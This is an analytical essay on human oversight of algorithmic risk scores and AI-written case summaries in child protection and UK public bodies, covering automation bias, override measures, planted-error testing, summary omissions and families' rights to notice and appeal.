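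His evidence includes people who trusted a system too much and people who overrode it badly. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct about three times as often as they were. American judges often depart from pretrial risk scores, frequently to detain people the tool recommended releasing. They also tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Explanations of a system's advice can make people trust it more when it is wrong, and training reduces automation bias but does not remove it.

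Green argues that oversight rules can do harm. They let an agency justify adopting a tool it does not fully trust by saying that someone will catch the errors, and then blame that person for missing them. After facial recognition led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green says an agency should improve or stop using an algorithm that needs many overrides.

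Green proposes that an agency justify a tool in writing before adopting it. The agency would first rule out uses that violate basic rights, then assess how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm could make most decisions that need little discretion. If a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people would decide alone. In the remaining cases, people would decide without the algorithm unless experiments showed that it improved their decisions. Developers would test the algorithm with lay volunteers and then with practitioners, and the agency would keep monitoring it after launch. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval to use surveillance technology.

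### What 1,411 professionals did with a biased system

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory system. They recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to.

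The applicants were 528 volunteers who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they could repay or keep money they had been lent. The researchers trained models to predict how well each applicant did. The "generic" models used gender and nationality and favored men and, less strongly, Germans. The "fair" models left both out. Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 saw recommendations from a fair model and 477 saw recommendations from a generic one. The researchers paid the professionals according to how well a chosen applicant had performed.

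Participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory "generic" system as the fair one, even though the researchers had warned them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Without AI, they somewhat favored women. With the fair system they showed no such preference, and with the generic one they discriminated against women. They also discriminated against Italian applicants when using the generic system, and the fair one did not reduce bias by nationality.

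Even when the system gave one applicant a much better grade, these professionals chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, barely more than chance. Most would have earned more by always following its advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this tendency to reject a system's advice algorithm aversion. But the advice still had enough influence to change which group was disadvantaged, so a county can't assume that a biased score is harmless just because its staff mostly ignore it.

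In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override. The experiment involved small payments and strangers on a screen, so it is weak evidence about caseworkers who know families and the law. Still, it suggests that a written warning about bias is poor protection.

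### How far Green's argument goes

The experiment supports Green's claim that people struggle to tell good advice from bad, but it does not show that they generally defer to advice. Douglas County's teams mostly disregarded their score, and Allegheny's staff corrected for many scores that a data fault had made too low. Green himself cites the Allegheny result and evidence that people use advice better when they make a preliminary decision before seeing it. Oversight can work under some conditions, and an agency has to find out whether it has created them.

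Coglianese and Lai's demand for a comparison with the existing process also applies to Green's demand for proof, because staff keep making their current mistakes while a county waits. This objection is weaker if the proof can be obtained, and Larimer County ran a randomized trial close to what Green asks for before it gave the score to every team. Tests on volunteers are less useful than Green hopes, since online volunteers relied on a risk prediction that experienced caseworkers might have ignored.

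Evidence gathered before launch that oversight works also goes out of date as staff leave, workloads grow and developers change the model. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (2024) therefore argues for continuous assessment of whether human control is effective. Green also wants monitoring, and the objections do not refute his main demand that agencies have evidence that human oversight works if they give it as their reason for trusting a tool.

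### Duties for a screening office

In May 2026 the European regulator, the EDPS, turned its earlier report into a *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, which EU institutions can use to assess themselves. The checklist does not bind an American county, but its items are specific enough to adapt, and most of them address one of the conditions that contribute to automation bias. The right-hand column below applies them to child protection, with invented limits that a county would have to adjust.

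| Item in the checklist | In a screening office |
|---|---|
| More than one person independently reviews high-impact decisions | When a team wants to close a report on a child who scores 16 or more, a second supervisor reads it and decides before learning what the team chose. |
| A written way to settle disagreements | If they disagree, a named manager decides the same day and records why. The report stays open until then. |
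| Records and analysis of every override | The note names the fact that led staff to depart from the score. An analyst compares overrides by team and by the family's race each month. |
| A maximum workload | No team takes more than 12 reports in a morning, and its members do no other work during the meeting. |
| Power to halt the system without reprisal | Any team member can have the score hidden for the rest of the meeting while the analyst checks it. |
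| Sampling of decisions | A reviewer rereads 10 percent of decisions, including those where staff agreed with the score. |
| Analysis of causes after a failure | The county examines the data, the screen and the workload before it considers disciplining anyone. |

The second supervisor must not know the team's decision in advance. Suppose the team and the supervisor would each miss 30 percent of wrongly closed reports. If they judge independently, both will miss only 9 percent (0.3 × 0.3). If the supervisor signs whatever the team has approved, the figure stays at 30 percent. The EDPS accepts both independent and sequential review. Sequential review leaves more time for reflection, but it makes it easy for the second person to copy the first decision.

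Unlike the second supervisor's review, sampling finds mistakes only after decisions have taken effect, and it may never catch a mistake about a family outside the sample. The county should therefore reread a larger share of the reports where a mistake would do the most harm, such as closed reports about babies.

### What an override rate leaves out

The EDPS suggests override frequency as one measure of oversight. Overrides are easy to count, but the count is of little use without a separate check on which ones were right. In this invented example, three offices each handle 1,000 reports, and following the score would lead to the wrong decision on 50 of them.

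| Office | Overrides | Wrong outcomes corrected | Right outcomes overturned | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 50 | 5 | 45 | 90 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

Offices A and B both override the algorithm 5 percent of the time, but A has corrected every error, while B has nearly doubled the number of errors. Office C never overrides the algorithm and makes fewer errors than B.

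Override rates from real systems are ambiguous. An audit of a Spanish tool for assessing domestic violence found that police followed it in 95 percent of cases, which could mean the tool was good or officers had stopped using their own judgment. Poland's override rate of under 4 percent understated disagreement, because advisers sometimes adjusted the answers they entered to get the group they wanted. In Colorado the score does not recommend a decision, so a county there would have to define what counts as an override before it could measure a rate.

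Managers should not set a target for how often staff override the algorithm. Staff who must disagree with 10 percent of scores can meet the target on reports where disagreeing makes no difference.

### Planting wrong scores

A better measure is how often staff notice an error that the county already knows about. In airport security, for example, software inserts fake threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments, and the screener learns at once whether she missed one. The EDPS recommends regularly planting anomalies where doing so will not harm anyone or make staff perform worse.

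Suppose a county runs 60 test cases over three months. Each is an old, closed report with the names changed, and the team looks up its history in a training copy of the database. In 20 cases the county makes the score too low, as if past foster placements were missing from the model's data. In another 20 it makes the score too high, as if the model had counted another family's reports. The last 20 have correct scores. Teams know that tests happen but not which reports are tests, and a manager outside the team withdraws each one as soon as the team decides. A panel of senior supervisors and a lawyer has already agreed on the right decision for each case, using the full, correct file.

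| Score shown | Test cases | Team questioned the score | Right decision when nobody questioned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | 20 | 14 | 5 of 6 |
| Too high | 20 | 6 | 7 of 14 |
| Correct | 20 | 4 | 15 of 16 |

Teams caught 70 percent of the scores that were too low and 30 percent of those that were too high. The test also included correct scores, because a team that questioned every score would catch every error. Teams questioned 20 percent of the correct scores, only 10 points below their rate for scores that were too high, so they hardly noticed when a score was too high. An overall figure of 20 errors caught out of 40 would have hidden the difference between the two kinds of error.

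The last column matters because staff can decide well without noticing a fault, as Allegheny's screeners seem to have done. Here the teams nearly always made the right decision when they had not questioned a low score, presumably because the allegation was clear. But they made the wrong decision in half of the cases where they had not questioned a high score, so the county should work on those first. It could have someone open the records behind every score of 18 or more before the team hears the score.

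With only 20 cases of each kind, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48 to 85 percent for low scores and from 15 to 52 percent for high ones. Sixty tests at 12 minutes each would take a five-person team 60 staff hours, so a small county might prefer to spread the tests over a year.

The county can also use the catch rates to estimate how many real errors staff are missing. Suppose that in the same three months staff reported 7 real scores that were too low and 6 that were too high. Dividing by the catch rates gives an estimated total of about 10 scores that were too low (7 ÷ 0.7) and 20 that were too high (6 ÷ 0.3). Scores that were too high would be twice as common, although staff reported fewer of them. This estimate works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones, so the county should copy them from errors it has found.

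The county could test for discrimination in a similar way. It could give two teams the same past report, with names that suggest different ethnic backgrounds. If teams repeatedly question a high score for one family and accept it for the other, human review is adding to the bias it is supposed to correct.

### Losing the skill to decide alone

Reviewers who always have a score may become worse at working without one. Green cites Bainbridge's warning that automating part of a job can weaken people's skills, and the EDPS gives the example of Air France Flight 447. In 2009, ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots failed to recognize that the plane had stalled, and all 228 people on board died. Investigators found that the pilots lacked adequate training to fly manually in those conditions.

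Screening teams are better placed than those pilots because they make the whole decision every day. Allegheny's junior screeners, who had never worked without a score, also handled low scores about as well as their senior colleagues. The skill most at risk is probably reading a family's history, because the Colorado score summarizes it. A busy team may start relying on a score of 4 instead of spending three minutes on old reports, as it used to.

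The EDPS checklist includes periodic tests of how well staff decide without the system. Twice a year, each screener could decide ten closed reports without scores and list the most important facts in each history. The county would compare the answers with an expert panel's and look for a decline over time. It should also hide the score from teams on one randomly chosen morning a month, so that they stay in practice for when the system is unavailable.

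### When to suspend the tool

Switching off a score is much easier than switching off a fully automated system, because screening teams can keep working without it. Doing so still has a downside, since children in Larimer County came to less harm when teams could see the score. One strange score is therefore reason enough to hide the score for a meeting, but not to shut the system down for a month.

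The county should suspend the score for everyone on the same day if wrong data has reached the model and nobody can say how many families are affected. In Allegheny, it would also have to turn off the preset decisions. Other reasons to suspend should be in writing before the tool goes into use, while nobody has a failure to defend:

- Teams catch fewer than 10 of 20 planted low scores in a quarter. If they could really catch 70 percent, bad luck would produce such a result only about twice in 100 quarters.
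- The workload goes over the maximum for two weeks in a row, so that staff no longer have time to check what they see.
- The developers change the model, and staff have not yet practiced with the new version.
- Tests show that teams treat otherwise identical families differently when they see a score, and that the difference shrinks when they don't.

The analyst should be able to suspend the score without asking the director, whose reputation may depend on the project. Restarting it should require the director to sign a statement of what went wrong and how the county tested the repair. If the tool keeps needing such interventions, EDPS and Green both advise taking it out of use until someone has fixed the design.

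Before the restart, staff should rescreen the reports they decided using wrong scores. They should begin with the ones they closed, because no investigator has seen those children.

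## Checking summaries and case notes written by AI

Language models now write part of what caseworkers read, and this text can influence a decision even without a score or recommendation. When a fault makes risk scores wrong, an agency can recalculate them and list the affected families. It is much harder to correct the error and identify those families when a summary is missing a sentence.

Some tools record a home visit, transcribe it and draft the case note or assessment from the transcript. Two of these, Magic Notes from the company Beam and Minute from a government AI team, are spreading in Britain's public sector (Parker, 2025, *Transcribing trust*). Other tools summarise evidence that somebody else wrote, so a caseworker sees a short version before opening the file.

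AI-written summaries or case notes would change how a screening team works. Larimer County's teams judge the new allegation without the score. If a language model summarized the hotline call, they would be relying on software for that judgment too.

### The Disclosure and Barring Service

The Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS) decides who may not work with children or vulnerable adults in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Anyone on its lists commits a crime by seeking such work. The DBS's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026) reports almost 110,000 people on the lists, including 6,431 added that year. Referrals, which often come from employers, rose by 9 percent.

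In October 2026 the DBS published an algorithmic transparency record for its Barring Referral AI Summary Tool. The UK government requires central bodies to publish such a record, with a few exemptions, for any tool that significantly influences decisions about people. Illingworth (2026) quotes the record at length in *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children*. For every referral that arrives through the online portal, the tool writes a PDF of the key information in the evidence, with a citation for each point, and attaches it when a caseworker first opens the case. The whole triage team of about 16 people, who take the first look at each case, is to use the tool for all of its roughly 1,200 cases a month. The team still reviews the evidence and makes every decision.

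One model describes images in words, a second lets the software search the documents for relevant passages, and a third, OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B, writes the text. Automated checks then test whether each statement follows from the passages found. As Illingworth points out, these checks cannot detect a page that the search missed. A summary could leave out that page and still pass with every citation correct.

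The DBS therefore depends on its staff to find omissions. Its listed safeguards are training, guidance, mandatory review of the source material, management oversight and quality sampling. Illingworth objects that this amounts to telling people who rely too much on a machine to rely on it less. The objection is a little unfair, because oversight and sampling check what staff do. The workload also looks manageable, since each caseworker gets three or four cases a day. That leaves about two hours per case if she does nothing else, which is enough to read a 60-page file at two minutes a page.

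There is little evidence on how accurate the summaries are. The DBS tested the tool on invented data, then on 15 redacted training cases of up to 60 pages each, then on about 140 real cases. Illingworth found no published figure for how often the summaries were right. Even if staff found no serious omissions in the 140 cases, the true rate of serious omissions could be as high as 2 percent, or about 25 cases a month. The annual report gives a "quality rate" of 99.94 percent for closed barring cases, but the tool was still in development that year, so the figure is weak evidence of the summaries' accuracy.

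A false statement in a summary is more likely to be discovered than an omission. Before the Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS) bars someone, it sends that person the information it is relying on and allows eight weeks for a reply. A teaching assistant could point out, for example, that the complaint was about a colleague with the same surname. But if the summary leaves out a second complaint and the caseworker closes the referral, nobody outside the DBS is likely to find out.

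### What the asylum figures show

Between May and December 2024, the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, piloted a tool that summarizes asylum interviews, as described in its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). Specialists read every summary before a caseworker could use it. They withdrew 9 percent as inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went ahead without a summary. Of the caseworkers who used the remaining summaries, 23 percent were not fully confident in them, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*.

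EIN, an immigration law information service, reported that the tool saved an average of 23 minutes per case. But specialists had already removed the bad summaries, so a caseworker who has to find the errors herself will save less time.

The Home Office gave all asylum caseworkers the AI tool for summarising interviews in April 2026. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (2026) found that experts checked only 0.3 percent of the summaries produced from April to July, and that the error rate was higher than in the pilot. Illingworth's *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (2026) reports that the Home Office checked 203 summaries and 45 failed. Open Rights Group campaigns against AI in immigration decisions, but it drew on ministers' answers and official documents.

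That is a failure rate of 22 percent. If the Home Office chose the 203 summaries at random, the true rate is probably between 17 and 28 percent, well above the pilot's 9 percent. The Home Office has not published the marking form, so a failure could mean a wrong date or a missing account of torture, and the standard may have changed since the pilot. Open Rights Group identifies the model as GPT-4o, which is far behind the best models now available. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes, but the Home Office would still need to check more than three summaries in a thousand to confirm that.

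The claimant can correct the record of her interview, but nobody shows her the summary, even though she is well placed to notice an error in it.

### Transcription in social work

Far more social workers use AI to write notes than to read referrals. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found that 85 local authorities were using transcription tools (quoted in CARE's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). For its study *Scribe and Prejudice*, the Institute interviewed 39 social workers from 17 authorities in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), a social care advice organization.

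Government Technology's *AI transcription in social work saving time* reports that almost all of the social workers thought the tools brought meaningful benefits. They said they spent less time on paperwork, and some said their relationships with families improved as a result. These are their own impressions. The study did not time their work with and without the tool, so it has no figure comparable to the Home Office's 23 minutes.

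It also did not count errors. The Institute warned that unpredictable output can put "harmful inaccuracies" into official documents, and CARE mentions records that wrongly warned of suicidal thoughts. The social worker who used the tool is expected to catch such mistakes. The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* reports that social workers accept full responsibility for the text but differ widely on how accurate it is and what reviewing it involves. One may compare a draft with her memory of the visit while another only corrects the spelling, and both would tell their manager that a person had checked it. Councils' own evaluations would not reveal the difference, because they focus more on efficiency than on the people receiving care.

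### Why text is harder to check than a score

An analyst can check whether a risk score was calculated correctly by redoing the calculation with the correct data, but a 60-page file has no single correct summary, and a language model may word its summary differently each time.

**Omissions.** Suppose an employer refers a teaching assistant after a pupil complains that he grabbed her arm. The file contains the complaint, his denial, an investigation that reached no conclusion and, on page 41, a scanned letter from his previous school about a similar incident. The summary covers the first three accurately but leaves out the letter. A caseworker who checks every citation in the summary would catch false statements but not the missing letter. To find that, they would have to read the file itself.

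**Wording.** A mother who has already explained a bruise twice may answer a third question with "I've told you this." A drafting tool could report that she repeated her earlier explanation or that she became defensive. The transcript supports either version, but they give different impressions of her, and a caseworker who was not there has no reason to suspect that another version was possible. The wording matters in child protection because a parent who seems uncooperative tends to get a higher risk rating, as in the Washington State records. EIN quotes a legal opinion that the asylum tools similarly "create new text for the Decision-Maker to consider" and do not simply organize the source.

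An error in an AI-written note can be copied into later documents, which then seem to confirm it. For example, a mother might say she has never thought about harming herself, and the software might drop the word "never". The social worker misses the error, and it passes into her assessment and then into a report for the court. A year later, another tool summarizes all three documents, and a new caseworker sees that they agree. If one reliable report would lead her to double her estimate of the odds of danger, three might lead her to multiply it by eight. But these three should count as one report at most, because they all rest on the same mistake.

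People who write notes by hand also forget things, choose loaded words and copy old errors. A social worker who writes up four visits from memory may well omit more than the software would, and a recording at least lets someone check the notes. These are good reasons to use the tools, but the social worker may still miss what the software left out, especially if she reads the polished draft before writing her own account.

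### A review procedure

The following procedure would suit a child protection agency that uses AI to write visit notes or summarize files. No study has tested it as a whole.

1. **Keep the source within reach.** Anyone who relies on the text can open the recording, transcript or document from the same screen. The agency keeps recordings until the time for challenging the decision has passed. Audio from a family's home is sensitive, so it also limits who can listen and sets a date for deletion.
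2. **Write a few lines before opening the draft.** After a visit, the social worker notes what she saw, what worries her and what she does not know. This takes about three minutes. If something in her lines is missing from the draft, she has found an omission. For a file summary, the caseworker reads the original complaint first.
3. **Link every claim to its evidence.** Each sentence leads to a page or a moment in the recording, and the software highlights any sentence without a link. It also lists the pages that no sentence cites. In the teaching assistant's case, page 41 would be on that list, and the caseworker would open it before closing the referral.
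4. **Leave the judgment for a person to write.** The social worker writes the analysis of what the facts mean, the decision and the reasons for it. She also writes down what a microphone misses, such as a child who went quiet when her stepfather came in. Where the child's own words matter, she copies them from the recording.
5. **Compare a random sample with the originals.** The reviewer reads the source and lists the important facts before she sees the generated text. She then records false statements, omissions and slanted wording separately, and marks the ones that could have changed the decision.
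6. **Correct the copies too.** The agency labels generated passages and keeps a log of the documents that reuse them. Whoever corrects an error also corrects those documents and tells the people who relied on them.

The fourth step is meant to keep the person who signs answerable for the reasons. A social worker who edits a ready-made conclusion may never know whether she would have reached it on her own.

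The sample has to be large enough to find rare mistakes. Suppose that 2 percent of summaries contain a serious omission and that an agency produces 1,200 summaries a month, as the DBS does. Checking 0.3 percent of them, the Home Office's rate, means reading about four, which gives an 8 percent chance of finding at least one serious omission. Reading 60 gives a 70 percent chance, and reading 150 gives a 95 percent chance. At an hour each, 150 checks would occupy about one full-time employee. That is a lot for a team of 16, but the agency could start with 150 a month and reduce the number if serious omissions turned out to be rare. Here too, the agency should draw a larger share of the sample from closed cases.

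Following links and skimming uncited pages also takes time. If the tool saves 23 minutes and the checks take 15, the caseworker still gains eight. If the checks take 30, the agency should stop using the tool for that kind of file rather than skip the checks. A second model could do some of the checking by reading the whole source and listing important facts missing from the draft, although both models may overlook the same faint handwriting. Current models can also read a 60-page file in full, which would remove the search step that can miss a page.

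### Evidence that agencies could still collect

The most useful missing figure is an error rate for notes that people write without AI, checked by the same reviewers to the same standard. Without it, nobody can tell whether a 22 percent failure rate is worse than the rate before AI. A council could get this figure by recording 100 visits with the families' consent, having social workers write half of the notes without AI, and comparing all 100 sets of notes with the recordings.

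Meers, Leishman, Salter and colleagues (2026), in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, ran a survey experiment with 1,127 carers in England to compare their views of notes with and without human review. They sorted the carers into "enthusiasts", "cautious adopters", "pragmatists" and the "resistant". Such a survey can help a council explain AI note-taking to families, but it does not measure whether human review finds mistakes.

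There is also no published evidence on whether caseworkers who read a summary first make different decisions from those who read the file first. The DBS could find out by withholding the summary in a random tenth of cases until the caseworker has made a first assessment. In the meantime, it could publish what its staff found in the 140 real cases it has already tested.

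## Giving families notice, reasons and a way to contest the decision

When an agency scores a family without telling the parents, they are in much the same position as an asylum claimant who never sees the summary of her interview. They know things that staff cannot find in any database. To use that knowledge, a parent has to be able to do four things:

1. Find out that the agency used an algorithm. Otherwise she has no reason to ask about it.
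2. See the records behind the score and have mistakes corrected.
3. Get reasons she can answer. She can't reply to "your family is high risk", but if the agency tells her that it counted four earlier reports, she can explain who made them.
4. Reach someone with the power to change the outcome.

New York City's Administration for Children's Services (ACS) uses a model to choose 200 or 300 open investigations a month for review by senior specialists, who can tell investigators to interview more people or bring in outside experts. The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025) found that ACS does not tell families, their lawyers or its own caseworkers when the model flags a case. A lawyer who defends parents in family court said that the documents her office receives contain no hint of the tool. Without notice, parents cannot ask why their case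 was flagged or contest the flag.

Jasmine Mitchell, a Brooklyn mother, went through two investigations that were eventually deemed unfounded. She blames the first on an ex-boyfriend and the second on a disgruntled business partner. Calls to the agency count toward the score, so the calls behind both investigations might count against her in a third, and she would have no chance to explain them.

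According to Defector's *New York's Use of AI for Family Policing*, ACS says the algorithms need no public oversight because they only decide which cases staff look at. But closer scrutiny is the harm many of these parents fear. ACS also concedes in its own audit that the model's predictions are "more likely to be incorrect than correct", since very few cases end in severe injury. Allegheny County is no more open with parents. EFF, a digital rights group, objects that families there and their lawyers can never learn their scores.

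### The case for secrecy at screening

Notice is hardest to give at screening, where many families do not know that anyone reported them. *Affected Community Perspectives on Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Services* (Chouldechova, 2020) cites federal figures showing that in 2018 agencies received reports about 7.8 million children and responded with an investigation or a milder alternative for 3.5 million. The families of the other 4.3 million or so may have heard nothing.

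Agencies have good reasons to withhold some of this information. A warning before the visit gives an abusive parent time to coach the child or hide an injury. The details of an allegation can reveal who made it, and a relative who fears being identified may not call again. Agencies also worry that parents who know what raises a score will try to manipulate it. New York's agency once refused to release its algorithm, saying that disclosure could endanger someone's life or safety.

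The danger of warning an abuser mostly passes once an investigator has seen the child. The caller still needs protection after that, but this only justifies withholding the caller's name and any details that would reveal it, not a parent's own records. The risk of manipulation is the weakest reason for secrecy, because many of the inputs are past events that nobody can change. A mother might avoid drug treatment if she knew that it raised her score, but she might also avoid it if she only suspected it did.

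Investigators in Colorado and Allegheny are not supposed to know the score, and a parent who learned it at the first visit could repeat it to them. So the county should tell her at that visit that it used a score and which records mattered, but wait until the investigation ends to give her the number. If the case goes to court sooner, her lawyer should get the score then.

Notifying families is harder when staff close a report without a visit. A letter could provoke a violent parent when nobody has checked on the child, and it would frighten many blameless families. Yet closed reports stay in the database and can raise a family's later score. The county could send no letter at the time but list the closed reports in the notice it sends after any later visit. A wrongly closed report harms the child most, and the child cannot appeal, so the teacher or nurse who called should be able to ask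 staff to review the decision.

### What the law gives a parent

European law is strongest on the right to reasons. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit too low. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's summary of its ruling, says that Dun & Bradstreet had to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she could understand which of her data it had used and how. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough. It might be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

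That last suggestion would work well for a risk score. In the invented example of a child with three earlier reports and a 14 percent risk, removing all three reports would lower the estimate to about 11 percent. The mother would learn that the reports mattered only a little, and could decide whether disputing them was worth the effort. According to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, the court ties the explanation to this purpose, because people need it to give their side and contest the decision.

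The ruling also requires a company that claims trade secrets to show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. National law cannot impose a blanket ban on access. In Europe, a confidentiality agreement like Larimer County's would not by itself defeat a parent's request. But the ruling applies only to decisions that Article 22 covers, and even after the SCHUFA case, a score that a screening team treats as background information might not count as such a decision.

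Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some of those cases. It applies when an organization bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system, even if a person makes the final decision. If the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 does not give them a right of appeal, and it may not cover child protection screening, because it is unclear whether screening tools count as high-risk.

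It is also uncertain when Article 86 starts to apply. The postponement to December 2027 covers the requirements in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so on a literal reading it already applies. But it depends on the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, which are postponed, so a parent who relied on it before December 2027 would probably face the objection that those rules do not apply yet.

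Britain's safeguards for fully automated decisions include a duty to tell the person about the decision, but the safeguards do not apply if a member of staff was meaningfully involved. The parent can still ask the council for the data it holds about her and have errors corrected, although the council can withhold social work records if releasing them would likely cause someone serious harm.

American federal law covers notice of the allegations but not of the score. States that take grants under the Child Abuse Prevention and Treatment Act must have investigators tell people the allegations at first contact, while protecting the caller. These states must also let anyone who disputes an official finding of abuse or neglect appeal it. A decision to investigate is not a finding, so the Act gives no appeal against it. The Act also lets agencies keep unsubstantiated reports on file to help assess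 future risk, the practice Mitchell objects to. A proposed New York law, the Digital Fairness Act, would require state and local agencies that use an automated decision tool on someone to tell that person and let them contest the decision.

A parent needs time and confidence to use any of these rights. *AI and the Public Sector* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2026), a paper for Open Rights Group, argues that it should not be up to individuals to find and challenge harmful systems. It proposes regular audits, which could include paying for expert technical evidence in court challenges.

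### What parents and communities have said

In *Calculated Risks*, Washington (2026) studied the New York model using more than 1,200 pages of records and 39 interviews with 12 Black parents. The parents said they felt its effects in the services they had to accept and in how caseworkers treated them. Some said ACS involvement during domestic violence had put them in more danger. Several said a flag had moved them up the public housing list. By the time of the study, ACS had gone from two predictive models to five, including some that prioritize families for housing.

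ACS does not tell parents about flags, so it is hard to know which of these experiences came from the model and which from an ordinary investigation. Parents may therefore suspect that the algorithm is behind every demand. The housing reports also suggest that a family with a low score could have grounds to contest it.

Earlier studies differ on whether more openness would help. In 2018 a New Zealand design group, Toi Āria, helped run workshops in the United States with 83 people, including families, agency staff and service providers. Toi Āria's *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* reports that distrust of the existing system was a large part of participants' discomfort with algorithms, and it recommends greater transparency and better communication.

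In *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022) worked independently of any agency and asked 35 people whether such tools should exist at all. Most had experience of the system as parents or worked in it. Of the 32 who answered a survey, 19 disagreed that current models would lead to better outcomes, 5 agreed and 8 were neutral. Only one trusted the agencies to make unbiased decisions. A mother whose child had gone into foster care said that parents already fighting the agency would now have to "fight this computer system" too.

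These participants wanted strict limits on what agencies could do with the tools and more control for affected families, rather than more transparency. Many preferred options with no algorithm, such as smaller caseloads, better-trained staff, or giving families the money that agencies spend on models. Others wanted to use the data to assess the system instead of the parents. The head of a private agency said that six past cases showed that the system had failed to help a family six times, and revealed nothing about the parents.

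An organization for affected parents supplied about a third of the participants, and the study included few former foster children and nobody under 18. People who wish an investigator had come sooner were therefore probably underrepresented. Still, the workshops show that a well-written notice will not satisfy someone who thinks the county had no right to score her family. Elected officials need to settle that objection in public before the county adopts a tool.

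### Does a human decision seem fairer?

For *Balancing Automation and Discretion*, Aljuneidi, Heuten and colleagues (2026) had 43 people use a self-service kiosk to renew an identity card and to apply for social housing. Researchers simulated the kiosk's AI behind the scenes. Participants dealt with an AI alone, an AI under human supervision, or a person advised by an AI. Neither the arrangement nor the stakes significantly affected their ratings.

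Aljuneidi and colleagues take this as a sign that standard measures miss something. A simpler explanation is that each arrangement had only about 14 people, so the study could reliably detect only very large differences, of roughly one standard deviation. In interviews, participants did value having a person involved if the oversight was more than symbolic. They wanted to explain their circumstances before the decision and to have a conversation afterwards that would help them appeal.

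A larger experiment did find a difference. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) asked 223 people about a city that looks for illegal holiday rentals. Participants rated an official working with an AI as more capable and better-intentioned than an AI alone, and those who thought the decision-maker capable and honest also tended to think the process fair. Two earlier studies reviewed in the paper, in which a person only supervised the system, found no significant difference.

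Neither experiment involved anything like an investigator coming to a family's home. A parent could also feel well treated by a friendly reviewer who never changes a decision. Whether or not it makes the process seem fairer, a county should talk to parents before ruling on an appeal because they may know something that changes the decision.

### A notice and an appeal

The letter below is for the mother of the ten-year-old boy with a score of 19, whom the screening team decided to visit. The investigator gives it to her at the end of the first visit, after speaking to the boy.

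> Dear Ms. Reed,
>
> We came to see you today because we received reports that Daniel is sometimes hungry, spends time at home alone and has missed appointments for his asthma. We do not yet know whether this is right. The law does not let us tell you who contacted us.
>
> Five of our staff decided on this visit. Among other things, they looked at a computer score that compares your family's records with those of other families. The score does not prove that you did anything wrong, and we never visit a family only because of a score. The investigator you met today has not seen it.
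>
> The records that raised the score most were 14 earlier reports to us and Daniel's four months in foster care when he was three. Please tell us if any of this is wrong, or if we should know more about it.
>
> You can ask for a review of the decision to investigate by calling Maria Lopez at the number on this letter. She took no part in the decision. She can correct our records, and she can end the investigation if we had no legal reason to start it. A review is free, and asking for one will not count against you. You can bring a friend or a lawyer, and we will find an interpreter if you need one.
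>
> We will send you the score when the investigation ends. If we go to court before then, we will give it to your lawyer.

The letter mentions the missed appointments because Ms. Reed may be able to explain them, for example if a clinic was using her old address. It leaves out the dates and the aunt's remark about late nights because they might reveal who called. A supervisor should check each letter for such clues. The investigator should also ask whether it is safe to leave the letter in the home, where a violent partner might read it.

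The appeal should be quick, because an investigation in Larimer County can last 60 days:

1. The parent asks by phone, in writing or through the investigator. The investigation continues in the meantime, since the child may be in danger.
2. Within two working days, the reviewer reads the original report and the family's records. She writes down her own view before she looks at the team's decision or the score.
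3. She talks to the parent, and asks about each record the parent disputes.
4. The data analyst corrects any wrong facts and runs the score again. If the mistake came from another agency, the county marks the record as disputed and asks that agency to fix it.
5. Within five working days of the request, the reviewer continues or ends the investigation and sends reasons that respond to what the parent said. She can't undo the visit, but she can attach the parent's explanation to the file so that the next screening team reads it.
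6. A parent who still disagrees can go to a hearing officer outside the agency, who can order the county to correct the record or end the investigation.
7. The analyst searches for the same mistake in other families' files. If a fault affects 400 families and 5 percent of them appeal, the county will hear from 20 and has to find the other 380 itself.

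## Testing whether people and algorithm together decide better

A county can correct every wrong record an appeal uncovers and still not know whether the score improves its decisions. To find out, it has to compare three arrangements: staff deciding without the score, the score applied as an automatic rule, and staff deciding with the score. Most evaluations compare only two, usually decisions made before and after staff started using the tool.

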